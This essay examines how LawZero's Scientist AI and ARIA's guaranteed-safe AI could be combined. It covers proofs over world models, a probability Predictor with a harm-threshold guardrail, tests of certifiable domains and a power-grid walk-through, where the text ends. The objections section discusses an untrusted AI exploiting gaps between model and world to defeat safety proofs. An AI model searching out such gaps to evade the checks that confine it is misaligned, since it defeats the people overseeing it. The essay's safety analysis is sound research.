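# Where scientist AI and guaranteed-safe AI could be combined: bounded engineered systems or open-world questions

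## What the two research programmes are and how far each claims to reach

Guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI are two approaches to making advanced AI systems safe. Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of methods for showing, by proof or a comparable mathematical guarantee, that the harm an AI system can do stays below a stated limit. The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, pursues one form of it in its Safeguarded AI programme. Scientist AI is a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the non-profit he founded. LawZero wants it to explain and predict the world without pursuing any goals there, and to give a probability for almost any statement it is given.

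Scientist AI and guaranteed-safe AI seem to complement each other. A proof about an AI system needs a mathematical model, and somebody has to come up with that model and judge how far to trust it. A machine that gave reliable probabilities could help with both jobs. Assigning proofs to engineered systems, such as power grids and aircraft, and probabilities to everything else is partly right, but it misdescribes what both camps have claimed. Nobody appears to have built or fully specified a system that combines the two approaches, so an account of the combination can only piece together what each camp has written about its own half.

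### Proofs about a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) defined the approach by three components. A world model predicts mathematically how the AI system's outputs would affect its surroundings. A safety specification states formally which effects are acceptable, often as an upper limit on the probability of some harm. A verifier determines whether the system meets the specification within the world model. When the verifier succeeds, it can produce a certificate, such as a mathematical proof, which may take enormous effort to find but which a short, simple program can check. Engineers can therefore let an opaque AI search for the certificate without trusting it, since a wrong certificate fails the check.

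In an invented household example, an AI controller heats a 150-litre hot-water tank through an element that delivers at most 3 kilowatts, and it gets a temperature reading every minute, accurate to half a degree. The safety specification is that the water never exceeds 60 °C. The world model is a single equation, in which the rate of warming equals the heating power divided by the product of the water's mass and its specific heat capacity. For this tank, that rate is at most 0.29 °C a minute. A fixed rule between the AI and the element cuts the power until the next reading whenever the sensor shows 59 °C or more. At worst, the water is at 59.5 °C when the sensor shows just under 59 °C, and it warms by 0.29 °C to 59.79 °C before the next reading cuts the power. This calculation is the certificate, and it holds whatever the AI does below the cut-off, so nobody has to understand the neural network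 inside.

The proof also holds only for the tank in the model, where the water is the same temperature throughout. Water in a real tank settles into layers with the hottest on top, so a tap that draws from the top could scald someone even if the proof has no errors.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, erring towards caution where feasible. A water tank has few such effects. They concede that for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, even a robust specification would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world.

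The definition is looser about what counts as a guarantee. It accepts a formal proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of harm or, where neither is available, an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing power grows. The paper grades each component on a scale. World models range from level 0 (no model) to level 5 (again no model, because the proof covers every possible world). The paper places Bengio's approach at level 2, a machine-learned generator of causal models that researchers test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models human scientists have already proposed. Bengio is a co-author, and the introduction names his early sketch of Scientist AI among the central examples of guaranteed-safe AI, so Scientist AI began as part of the programme from which it now seems separate.

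The fit is weaker on the verifier scale, which goes up to 10. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where there is a known bound on how much the verifier can have missed after a finite run. Level 6 covers probabilistic inference that becomes correct only as computation grows without limit, and a Scientist AI answer on its own seems to belong there.

### Probabilities for statements

The core of Scientist AI is a neural network called the Predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Predictor as taking a statement *y* and a context *x* and returning a number, *Q*(*y* | *x*). Training pushes that number towards the posterior probability *P*ₙ(*y* | *x*), which is what a perfect reasoner would assign after updating a fixed prior *P*₀ on a fixed dataset *D*ₙ. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* (2026),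 the input is the sentence "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. This output estimates the probability that the sentence is true, whereas an ordinary language model computes probabilities for which words come next.

Most text available for training consists of people's claims, and people are often wrong or have reasons to mislead. LawZero addresses this with a step called contextualization, which sorts the data before the Predictor is trained on it. LawZero enters direct measurements, the results of executed code and proven theorems as facts. It enters nearly everything else as a record that a particular source made a particular claim, with the date and setting. The statement "someone claimed X" is then true even when X is false. The truth of X becomes a hidden variable, one possible cause of the claim among others, such as the speaker's interests.

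In the hot-water example, a brochure's claim that the tank mixes evenly would enter the data as "the manufacturer wrote that the tank mixes evenly". A user could ask separately for the probability that the tank actually mixes evenly, and the Predictor would estimate it from the brochure, thermometer readings and whatever else it had learned about brochures. Text that expresses goals or threats would also enter the data as evidence about the people who wrote it, which should make the Predictor less likely to imitate them.

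A second requirement is that no training signal may depend on what happens in the world after the Predictor gives an answer, so training never rewards an answer for what it causes. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers when asked, and the guardrail relies on this ability. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software has the Predictor estimate the probability of a named harm both with and without the release. If release raises the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*)) by more than a chosen threshold, the software returns a "no prediction" symbol instead.

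LawZero illustrates this with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that the steps would work and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to the harm. LawZero does not give the chance of harm if the answer is withheld. If we assume it is 1 per cent, releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by about 3.75. A threshold of 0.1 would allow the odds to rise by only about a tenth, so the answer would be withheld. Bengio and colleagues also offer a formal argument that training is unlikely to yield a dangerous Predictor, but it covers hidden aims within the Predictor, not honest mistakes.

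### Three ways to join them

The Predictor and its companion components could suggest world models for the verifier to use. This role has the clearest published support. Dalrymple and colleagues describe networks that learn a posterior over whole theories given the data, and propose them as a source of world models. For the tank, Scientist AI might offer two candidates, one with even mixing and one with layers, and weight them by the evidence. It may state its theories in plain English, but a verifier needs mathematics, so someone or something has to translate them and somebody has to audit the translation. The safety advantage is that auditors or a measurement can still expose a bad suggestion before anyone relies on a proof.

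One way to combine the programmes is for engineers to write the model and prove their result, while the Predictor estimates how likely the assumptions are to hold. Dalrymple and colleagues explain in a footnote how such an estimate could be used. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan with a proof over *n* steps should meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in ten thousand and a thousand steps, that is about 90 per cent. They assume that there is reason to believe in some ε, and using a Predictor to supply it is an inference from the two designs. If ε is an estimate, the final probability is an estimate too, even if the proof is rigorous.

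The two programmes could divide the work, with a proof covering the part of a problem that engineers can model and the Predictor answering the remaining questions. The proof would address whether the water stays below 60 °C, and the Predictor could estimate the probability that a tenant who wants hotter baths will bypass the cut-off, which the physics doesn't cover. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for something similar, saying that one system may use strong models of its engineering and weaker ones of its social surroundings. This arrangement gives the Predictor the most responsibility, because no certificate covers its answers about the tenant.

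### How ARIA's declared scope moved

In 2022 the software engineer David Dalrymple published Open Agency Architecture, a forerunner of the ARIA programme he later led as its first director. He and his co-authors have since credited a related idea, Eric Drexler's 2023 Open Agency Model, in which a safe AI system is made of interacting parts that separately specify a problem, solve it and check the solution.

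In the programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", a set of AI components that would build an auditable model of a task, search for proofs about an autonomous agent within that model, and let the agent operate only inside agreed limits. He promised a demonstration in at least one narrow domain by the end of the programme. His examples were electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and the allocation of radio channels in 5G networks. Engineers call most of these cyber-physical systems, in which software and data interact with physical or operational processes.

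Dalrymple's plans for guaranteed-safe AI extended beyond machines, though that choice of examples probably gave people the idea that they did not. He preferred areas where science had reached a solid consensus and where small differences at the start did not make forecasts unreliable, but his list of areas under exploration also included infectious-disease epidemiology and climate prediction. He wanted the programme's modelling tools to connect such fields, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change the demand for electricity in a grid model. He expected to have something to show in the narrow domain within a few years. In the longer term, he hoped that governments and companies would agree to use frontier AI, the most capable general models, only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the acute danger had passed. He thought they might accept this arrangement if it lasted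 less than fifteen years and delivered more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI during that time.

The programme originally had three technical areas: tools for modelling and proof, machine learning, and applications. The plan changed in November 2025. Dalrymple explains in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that he abandoned the main phase of the machine-learning area shortly before applications closed because every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general models would soon acquire most of the skills the programme had meant to pay for, and that he would more likely than not have selected no team. The money went to the tools instead. Nora Ammann puts the sum at £18 million in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the second version of the thesis. By then she had succeeded Dalrymple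 as programme director, and he had become a technical advisor.

This was the change that mattered most for a combination with Scientist AI. The machine-learning tasks in the 2024 thesis had included conjecturing a distribution over mathematical models from data alone, and training networks to approximate coherent probabilistic reasoning over a world model, which are very nearly the jobs of a Predictor. ARIA stopped funding dedicated work on these tasks because it expected ordinary frontier models to do them well enough, not because it thought the work was misguided. LawZero's case for a new kind of training rests on a separate question, whether such models give calibrated probabilities.

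ARIA then cut the programme further. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, announced that the agency would not go ahead with the planned second phase of cyber-physical applications and would concentrate on cybersecurity. Projects already under way would run to completion, and a few might be extended. The team on one of these projects, on pharmaceutical supply chains, had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes.

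ARIA attributes the cut to the pace of AI progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available. The applications were meant to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that is far safer than a general chat interface, but the demonstration is much less useful if anyone can get a powerful model without those safeguards. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on the gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme turned towards making society more resilient. Neither reason is a finding that proofs are infeasible for grids or supply chains, so the decision is little evidence of where certification can work. However, it also removed the trials that would have produced the best evidence.

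The funded demonstrations narrowed, but the ambitions for the tools grew. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple already wanted the tools to reach beyond the control of physical systems to software and hardware verification, groups of interacting AI agents and "more informal knowledge". Ammann describes the frontier along two axes, scope and scale. Scope is the kind of system that people can model and verify at all, from discrete to continuous, from deterministic to probabilistic, and from pure software to software entangled with physics and learned components. Scale is how close the verified result comes to real use, from an isolated lemma to a maintained system that withstands attack.

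Cybersecurity comes first because the need is urgent and there is a precedent. HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested formally verified components on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. The components, among them the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attack. Proofs had always taken disproportionately more effort as systems grew, and Ammann is betting that AI will change that. A funding call open until 1 July 2026 invited teams either to build and verify security-critical components or to attack them. The current programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

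Beyond that first focus, Ammann lists energy, transport and medical devices, and then scientific modelling, including epidemiology, ecology and macroeconomics. For scientific modelling, she says the goal is "not certified autonomy", and she expects that verification may have to target consistency instead of correctness. A model of an economy can be consistent, with compatible parts and explicit assumptions, and still be wrong about next year. So she is claiming that formal tools can help in macroeconomics, but not that they can certify the outcome.

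### What Scientist AI claims to cover

LawZero's declared scope has been wide from the start and has changed much less than that of guaranteed-safe AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described a machine with two parts. One generates weighted theories to explain observations, and the other uses them to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. They call the first part a "world model", a looser use of the term than in guaranteed-safe AI, since the theories may be in natural language. They foresaw three uses: speeding up scientific research, guarding against harmful actions by AI agents, and helping to build still more capable AI safely. The scope also includes people, and they argue that a system can model agents, including humans who deceive, without being an agent itself.

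The 2026 statements keep this breadth and define its limits more precisely. LawZero's *Research* page describes understanding "even of arbitrary depth and scope". In the technical paper of July 2026, Bengio and colleagues confine the Predictor to statements that are either true or false. "Red is the best colour" gets no probability of its own and enters the data only as something a person said. They acknowledge two gaps in the claim to cover everything else. First, they specify the requirements for contextualization but offer no finished algorithm for it. Second, training data contain few plain facts outside mathematics and formal science, so they assume that the Predictor will carry over the distinction between a claim and a truth from fields where it has seen both. They say this assumption still needs validation. The breadth of Scientist AI is therefore least secure on informal, human questions,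 where proofs are least available and guaranteed-safe AI would most need a partner with that breadth.

### Why "proofs for machines, probabilities for the rest" is too simple

The guaranteed-safe AI programme has never been limited to narrow domains. Dalrymple and colleagues give worked examples ranging from translating computer code to household robots, medical diagnosis and a "climate agent" that proposes geoengineering with a proof that it stabilises the climate. They sketch each example in a few lines, with a problem, a specification and a world model. For diagnosis, they call for "a model of the human body" without saying who could write it. The examples show what the researchers aim to do but are not evidence that it can be done.

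Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model yields a weak guarantee rather than a false one. Second, an AI that could carry out an elaborate and dangerous plan would itself need an accurate picture of the world, which suggests that accurate models are possible. Third, every safety method relies on some beliefs about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. The first and third replies are sound as far as they go, although a guarantee can become too weak to be useful. The second makes it plausible that a very capable machine could contain a good enough model, but leaves open whether people could audit that model or a verifier could compute with it.

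A Predictor can cover a limited domain. Bengio and colleagues propose it as an extra layer of safety for narrow AI agents, such as one that drives a car or runs a drug-discovery robot, where it would estimate whether the agent's next action could cause harm. Their short-term plan, which is more modest, is to fine-tune an existing frontier model to serve as a guardrail. In 2025 they acknowledged that researchers had tried the inference methods behind the long-term design only on domain-specific theories, short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier model to generate. The approach with the widest declared scope therefore had its first technical results in small, well-defined domains, where proofs are also strongest.

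## How to test whether a domain is bounded enough to certify

A domain is bounded when engineers can list and limit in advance everything that affects the safety of a system working in it. Hardly any real setting fully meets that standard, so engineers need to determine how much they must list and limit for a proof to be useful. That depends on how much the proof relies on its world model, which is less than people often assume.

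### A world model that supports proofs

In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview with Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said he wants a world model that can settle questions such as whether someone can prove that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent. He contrasted this with the simulator many people imagine, which starts from the present and plays out one future. If a safety case relied on such a simulator, anything exposed to the weather would need a forecast years ahead, which nobody can produce.

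Invented figures show how such a proof could work. Suppose science supports three limits for one ocean in a given week. The chance that at least one hurricane is active is at most 0.2. If one is active, the chance of a second is at most 0.2, and if two are active, the chance of a third is also at most 0.2. The chance of three at once is then at most 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, and calculating it doesn't require forecasting any individual storm. The limits need scientific justification, though, because warm water that feeds one hurricane may feed others. If that raised the second and third limits to 0.3, the product would be 1.8 per cent and the proof would fail.

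For physical systems, Dalrymple mentions port-Hamiltonian reasoning, which tracks the energy stored in each part of a system and the energy that passes between parts. For example, if a weight on a spring with a stiffness *k* of 100 newtons per metre has a total energy *E* of half a joule, it can never move further than √(2*E*/*k*), or 10 centimetres, from its resting point. If outside pushes can add at most another half joule, the limit becomes 14 centimetres. Both limits hold indefinitely, whereas predicting where the weight will be in an hour would take very precise measurements.

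Larger systems need assume-guarantee reasoning, which means proving that one part behaves safely if its surroundings meet stated assumptions. Engineers or an AI then have to prove those assumptions from a model of the surroundings, and repeat this for wider surroundings until they reach assumptions that come from science.

Dalrymple is optimistic because the science behind infrastructure is compact and well tested. Good theories are short compared with the designs that engineers base on them, such as a graphics chip with billions of components. Physicists have also tested their theories at energies and lengths many orders of magnitude beyond anything that affects a power grid. A proof could therefore be too long for anyone to read and still rest on assumptions that the scientific community could audit. He thinks the audit might take many thousands, or even hundreds of thousands, of scientists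 with AI assistance.

This argument is good when applied to electricity and mechanics. It is weaker for two of the domains he lists as promising, biopharmaceutical manufacturing and supply chains, because cell cultures and customs offices do not follow short equations. A proof about a particular grid or factory would also need measurements that short laws do not supply.

The assumptions have to be explicit, but neural networks can still contribute to the proof. A network might propose a solution to the equations for a flow of air, and a checker could put the solution back into the equations and measure how badly it misses. (Showing that a small miss means a small error in the flow takes a further argument, which may be hard to find when the flow is turbulent.)

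Nobody can use such a world-modelling tool yet. Dalrymple expected ARIA's researchers to publish the theory, at several hundred pages, in September 2026, and useful tools to follow at the end of 2027. He also restricts the approach to uses where people can reliably audit the definition of a safety hazard. He roughly estimates that a stricter category, tasks where only one answer satisfies the specification, makes up 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. Permitting only one answer is useful because it prevents a confined AI from slipping anything else into its output.

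### Six tests, in order

Neither programme seems to have published a checklist for deciding where to attempt a certificate. The following tests are inferred from what a proof needs: a model to reason about, a specification to meet, and some reason to think the real system still resembles the model. An invented hospital pump illustrates them. It gives a patient one milligram of painkiller at the press of a button, then does not respond to the button for six minutes.

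The first test is whether engineers can list the state variables, the quantities that determine what the system can do next. For the pump, these include the amount and concentration of the drug, the position of the plunger and the time since the last dose. The list passes if anything left off it can affect the dose only by changing something on it. It fails if accident investigations keep turning up new items. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, and US investigators found that its software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a white paper from a motor-industry consortium, draws on an inventory by Roger Rivett that covers the road network, everyone who uses it, the weather and the interactions among them. Such an inventory helps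 engineers notice omissions, but it isn't enough for a proof, because "road users" is only a category and a proof needs limits on what each road user might do.

Engineers next need to know whether the dynamics, the rules by which those variables change, are settled science. The pump passes because the volume it delivers equals the plunger's area times the distance the plunger travels. The patient's response to the drug is much less settled because it varies with age, illness and other medicines. The dynamics are probably settled if independent experiments agree across the whole operating range and their errors are known, and probably not if analysts have to refit the model whenever conditions change.

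The next step is to check for limits on disturbances, the outside influences that the controller does not choose. The strongest limit is one enforced by physics or a protective device, such as a syringe that holds only 30 milligrams. A well-supported limit on the probability of a large disturbance can also be enough. The largest disturbance observed so far does not count as a limit. Ammann's programme pays theorists to design modelling languages that can soundly over-approximate a domain, meaning that the model permits everything the real system can do and perhaps some things it cannot.

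*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a shield for a car near pedestrians that overrides the controller when an action would be unsafe.

With a deterministic model, the shield had to allow for the worst case, which made the car overly cautious. A probabilistic model of pedestrians reduced that caution but gave a weaker guarantee. In practice, a domain fails this test when limits wide enough to hold would leave the system unable to do its job.

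The fourth test is whether engineers can write the harm in terms of the listed variables. With a six-minute lockout, no more than eleven doses can fall within any hour, counting one at each end, so engineers can prove that the pump never gives more than 11 milligrams in an hour. The hospital cares about whether the patient keeps breathing, but that depends on the patient's body, which is not in the model. A doctor therefore has to judge, outside the proof, whether 11 milligrams in an hour is safe for this patient.

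Even a good model can stop matching the real system, so a monitor has to detect the mismatch. The pump could compare the plunger's movement with the reading from a flow sensor and stop if they disagree. Detecting the fault and reaching a safe state must together take less time than the fault takes to do harm. The test is easier to pass where stopping is safe, as it usually is for a painkiller pump but not for an aircraft in flight.

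Last, engineers have to ask whether they can bound people's influence, so that the guarantee holds whatever people do within stated limits. The lockout does this for the button, because it works the same way whether the patient or a relative presses it. It does not protect against a nurse loading a syringe at five times the intended concentration, after which the same eleven presses deliver 55 milligrams. If someone can break an assumption, the engineers need either a barrier to prevent it or a justified limit on how often it happens.

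A claim must pass all six tests, since a proof is no better than its weakest assumption. When a claim fails, engineers can often choose a narrower one that passes. In his interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple gives the example of protection against engineered diseases. He would verify that an automated factory makes only masks, instead of trying to prove that a genetic sequence is harmless. The masks would protect people whatever the sequence turned out to be.

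### Verified software, the most bounded case

Software comes closest to passing every test because its designers create most of the world that the model describes. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can reach which memory and devices. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code always behave as an abstract specification requires. The proof covers every possible input, which testing could not do. Later proofs showed that the specification keeps programs from interfering with one another, and that the compiled code on certain processors matches the C. The original proof took about twenty person-years.

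DARPA's HACMS programme tested such software on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Before the work began, professional attackers had little trouble breaking into the helicopter's computers. The engineers then rebuilt the critical software around seL4 and other verified components. They gave the attackers six weeks, with control of one part of the onboard computer from the start, but the attackers could not get from there to the flight controls.

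This is unusually good evidence for a narrow claim, since the attackers were free to try things that the people who wrote the proofs had not thought of. The proofs did not cover the rotor, the weather or a jammed navigation receiver, and Klein's team had assumed that the hardware worked as documented. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that let attackers extract secrets from common processors by measuring how long operations take. The kernel's proofs did not cover timing, so a system could satisfy every theorem and still leak secrets. Even in the most bounded domain, engineers have to keep checking what the model leaves out.

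### Six domains compared

The grades in the following table are judgements, and each applies only to the claim named beside the domain.

| Domain and claim | Variables | Dynamics | Disturbances | Harm | Monitor | People | What engineers could certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified software: programs stay separate | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Partly | Pass, without physical access | The claim, on trusted hardware |
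| Grid controller: frequency stays within limits | Pass | Pass | Partly | Pass | Pass | Partly | The claim, for listed outages |
| Medical-device controller: dose stays below a limit | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Partly | The dose, but not the patient's recovery |
| Automated driving: no collision the car could avoid | Partly | Partly | Fail | Partly | Partly | Fail | Braking and speed on restricted routes |
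| Medicine supply chain: no spoiled batch reaches a patient | Partly | Partly | Partly | Pass | Partly | Partly | Handling rules, if the records are true |
| Epidemic policy: deaths stay below a limit | Partly | Partly | Fail | Partly | Fail | Fail | Consistency of the model, but not the outcome |

A grid controller does well on this test because the physics of power flow is well established and operators measure the grid continuously. Its weak point is the list of outages planners consider, since one storm can bring down several lines whose failures they treated as independent. The medical device does as well only because its claim covers the device's behavior up to the needle and excludes the patient's response.

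Automated driving is the hardest to place, because the car and the street belong in different grades. Engineers understand braking very well, but the street is an open context. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) argues that using AI in such a context produces emergent complexity, which then makes the safety assurance itself uncertain. The paper is especially concerned with cases where nothing has broken but the car's intended functions are inadequate for the situation. The pedestrian model in *Towards Responsible AI* shows how much a proof may have to leave out. To stay small enough to check, the model divides positions and speeds into coarse steps and does not distinguish how pedestrians behave in different contexts. The shield controls only the brakes, although steering gently would sometimes avoid a person more efficiently.

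Narrowing the domain improves the grade. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework* considers only electric shuttles and pods that travel at up to 20 miles an hour, weigh at most 3.5 tonnes and initially keep to a fixed route or area. Once its brakes act, a vehicle that slows at 5 metres per second squared needs about 8 metres to stop from 20 miles an hour and 32 metres from 40. The low speed therefore reduces how far ahead the model has to be right, and a fixed route lets engineers survey every junction. Neither limits what a child at the kerb may do, so the framework still relies on monitoring the vehicles in service.

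An epidemic policy fails the test even with better equations. Standard infection models are well understood, but they take the rate of contact between people as an input, and people change that rate in response to the policy and to news of the disease. A monitor would also detect problems too late. If infections double every three days and reports lag by twelve days, there are sixteen times as many infections by the time officials see the number. Formal tools can still find contradictions in such a model, which fits Ammann's more modest aim for scientific modelling.

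### What ARIA's application projects found

ARIA's first round of application projects could have supplied evidence for these grades, and the medicine supply chain project SAILS, led by the software company HASH, did supply some. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* reports what the team learned in 2025 from interviews covering more than 40 companies. The team also generated synthetic data to try its mathematical models on.

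The team found that some parts of the business already have rules precise enough for a specification. A refrigerated medicine may have to stay between 2 and 8 °C, and a batch that has strayed outside its range must not reach a customer before someone has assessed it. HASH also proposes a safety layer for manufacturing that rejects any recipe outside validated limits for temperature, pressure or mixing speed. But HASH concedes that for planning factories five to ten years ahead, the system could offer only probability estimates under different assumptions. Claims from the same industry can therefore belong in very different rows of the table.

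Some of the proposed safety rules are better suited to proof than others. The rule against releasing a batch marked as failed is a simple condition on a record. HASH also wants the system to always detect temperature excursions correctly. No proof about software can guarantee that, because a sensor may be broken or in the wrong corner of the container.

The main barriers were practical rather than mathematical. Companies often could not get usable data out of their equipment, and suppliers were unable or unwilling to share theirs. Experienced planners did not write down the reasons for their decisions, including when they could bend a rule. Many interviewees did not want full automation soon and asked for systems that let people check and change recommendations. HASH therefore expects companies to begin with shared data and warnings, and to allow automatic action only as the last step.

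Dei Vilkinsons, a co-lead of SAILS, has since gone further, claiming in a notebook on the Ink & Switch website that supply chains are complex but "structurally modelable". He proposes Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens stand for things such as batches or lorries and move between places when an event occurs. In an extended version, each token also carries quantities that change continuously and at random, such as a batch's temperature. An analyst can ask whether any sequence of events leads to a forbidden state, or put an upper bound on the probability that one does.

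This shows convincingly that engineers can list the variables, but not how long customs clearance will take during a port strike, or how likely a strike is to coincide with a surge in demand. Vilkinsons rightly points out that a proof can cover rare combinations that no historical test contains, but the proof covers only combinations that the model represents. HASH sells software for this market, and its report outlined pilots for 2026 but gave no results from a working certified controller. SAILS is therefore better evidence about what the domain is like than about whether certification works there.

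SAFER-ADS has contributed less evidence. The University of York announced it as a study of how developers could safely use frontier AI within a complete automated driving system, tested in simulation. The team wanted to connect theoretical solutions with the car industry's safety practice, and cited recalls and the Tempe collision as signs of the difficulty. The project does not appear to have published results, so the low grade for driving is based on other evidence.

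### Does a model only move the uncertainty?

Sceptics of formal verification point out that a proof is about symbols, not the physical system they describe. For example, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally checked the design of the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The check could rule out design errors for every permitted input, but it could not rule out a defective transistor or a failed landing. The sceptics add that no self-driving car comes with a proof that it will not crash, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money.

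Defenders reply that engineers have long built bridges from approximate models and that bridges seldom fall down, but bridge codes are written for designers who want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could look for a plan that satisfies every written rule and fails for a reason the rules omit. This is the more serious form of the objection, because guaranteed-safe AI is meant to let people use an AI they do not trust. An ordinary safety margin for weather and worn parts may not be enough when the AI can search for gaps between the model and the world. The objection applies to every row of the table, but it is weakest where the controller has few possible actions to search through, as when an AI can only choose when a pump gives its next dose.

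A second objection is that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. In 2022 researchers simulated twenty minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, about two billion atoms. Predicting what a new virus would do to a human body is vastly harder. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that proofs of this sort would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple's distinction between proofs and simulations answers part of this objection, since proving a limit on energy or dose does not require simulating every atom. It does not help when nobody knows a conserved quantity or a threshold that separates harmless sequences from harmful ones. The objection therefore rules out a proof that a DNA sequence is safe or that an epidemic policy will work, but not a proof about a pump's dose or about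 a factory that makes only masks.

The same speaker broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but thinks this approach is uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI. Dalrymple's own estimate of 5 to 12 per cent of GDP supports this, because even he expects a system confined to uniquely specified tasks to produce much less than an unrestricted one. That is a reason to doubt that companies would accept the restriction voluntarily, but it does not count against certifying a controller that somebody already wants.

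Sceptics also doubt that AI will remove the main obstacles soon, because it helps more with finding proofs than with writing models and specifications or collecting measurements. The SAILS interviews support them on the difficulty of both writing models and specifications and collecting measurements. A better theorem prover cannot recover a supplier's confidential data or a planner's unwritten reasons. These obstacles are smaller for software, where the code is available, and for a grid whose operator already measures what the model needs.

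A buyer can verify a proof about a DNA synthesiser without knowing whether the machine on the bench matches the design in the proof. Someone has to inspect the machine's parts, and keep inspecting them if people can tamper with it. The problem is worse for a chatbot on a remote server, because the user cannot see which program is running. It is manageable for a power grid or a hospital pump, because regulators and owners already inspect such equipment.

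In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Labenz suggested to Dalrymple that someone who does not know how far to trust a world model seems only to be moving uncertainty from one place to another. Dalrymple answered that science is compact, which is a good answer where it holds. The uncertainty then moves from an opaque network to a few written assumptions that many people can test and that engineers can reuse for the next controller. But a proof that puts the risk at one in a million still gives little assurance if the model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being wrong in a way that matters.

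The move is therefore worthwhile when the assumptions are easier to check than the original claim. They clearly are for a kernel and a pump, and mostly are for a grid. For driving and supply chains, it depends on the assumption. An engineer can measure a braking distance or test a sensor, but cannot inspect a pedestrian's intentions. For an epidemic policy, the assumption that people will keep following the rules is about as uncertain as the death toll the proof is supposed to bound.

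## Pairing the two on a power-grid controller, step by step

The grid controller did well on the tests for a bounded domain, so this section uses it to show how Scientist AI and guaranteed-safe AI could be combined from start to finish. The physics in the example is standard, but the equipment and probabilities are invented. The order of the steps is inferred from what the two programmes propose separately.

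### What happens when a power station fails

The large generators on a 50 Hz grid all spin in step. When a power station fails, customers go on drawing the same power, so the shortfall comes out of the energy stored in the rotation of the remaining machines, and they slow down. That energy depends on the square of the speed, which is where the 2 comes from in the formula for how fast the frequency begins to fall:

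rate = *f*₀ × Δ*P* / (2*E*)

Here *f*₀ is the nominal frequency, Δ*P* is the lost power and *E* is the rotational energy left in the machines still running. If a grid loses 1.8 gigawatts (GW) and *E* is 150 gigawatt-seconds (GW·s), the frequency starts to fall at 50 × 1.8 / 300, or 0.30 Hz per second. If *E* is only 120 GW·s, the rate is 0.375 Hz per second. Wind farms, solar farms and batteries usually connect through power electronics and add little to *E*, so *E* tends to be low on windy, sunny days.

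EirGrid, which operates the Irish transmission grid, limits the rate of frequency change to 1 Hz per second, measured over half a second, and both results are well within that. The limit is partly there because many small generators have relays that disconnect them when the frequency changes too fast. Many British relays used to act at 0.125 Hz per second, which both results exceed. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a British transmission line, and a wind farm and a gas-fired station lost output almost at once. Small generators then disconnected too, about 350 MW of them because of those relays. In total, the grid lost nearly 1.9 GW of generation, while the operator was holding reserves for 1 GW. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and automatic equipment cut off about 1.1 million customers. Owners have since had to raise the relay setting to 1 Hz per second.

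### From records to a set of models

In the example, the operator wants an AI to control a fleet of batteries that can supply up to 2 GW. The safety specification is that the frequency never falls below 49.2 Hz after the largest power station fails.

The Predictor and its companion components begin by reading the operator's records. Frequency traces from past failures enter the data as measurements. A letter in which the owner of a solar farm says that he has changed his relay enters as a claim, and inspection reports help to estimate how often such claims are true. The output is a list of candidate models with probabilities:

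| Model | Stored energy | Power lost | Initial fall | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many large machines running | 150 GW·s | 1.8 GW | 0.30 Hz/s | 60% |
| Few large machines running | 120 GW·s | 1.8 GW | 0.375 Hz/s | 39% |
| Few large machines, and some small generators with old relays | 120 GW·s | 2.4 GW | 0.50 Hz/s | 1% |

In the last model, another 0.6 GW of small generators disconnects as soon as the frequency starts to fall.

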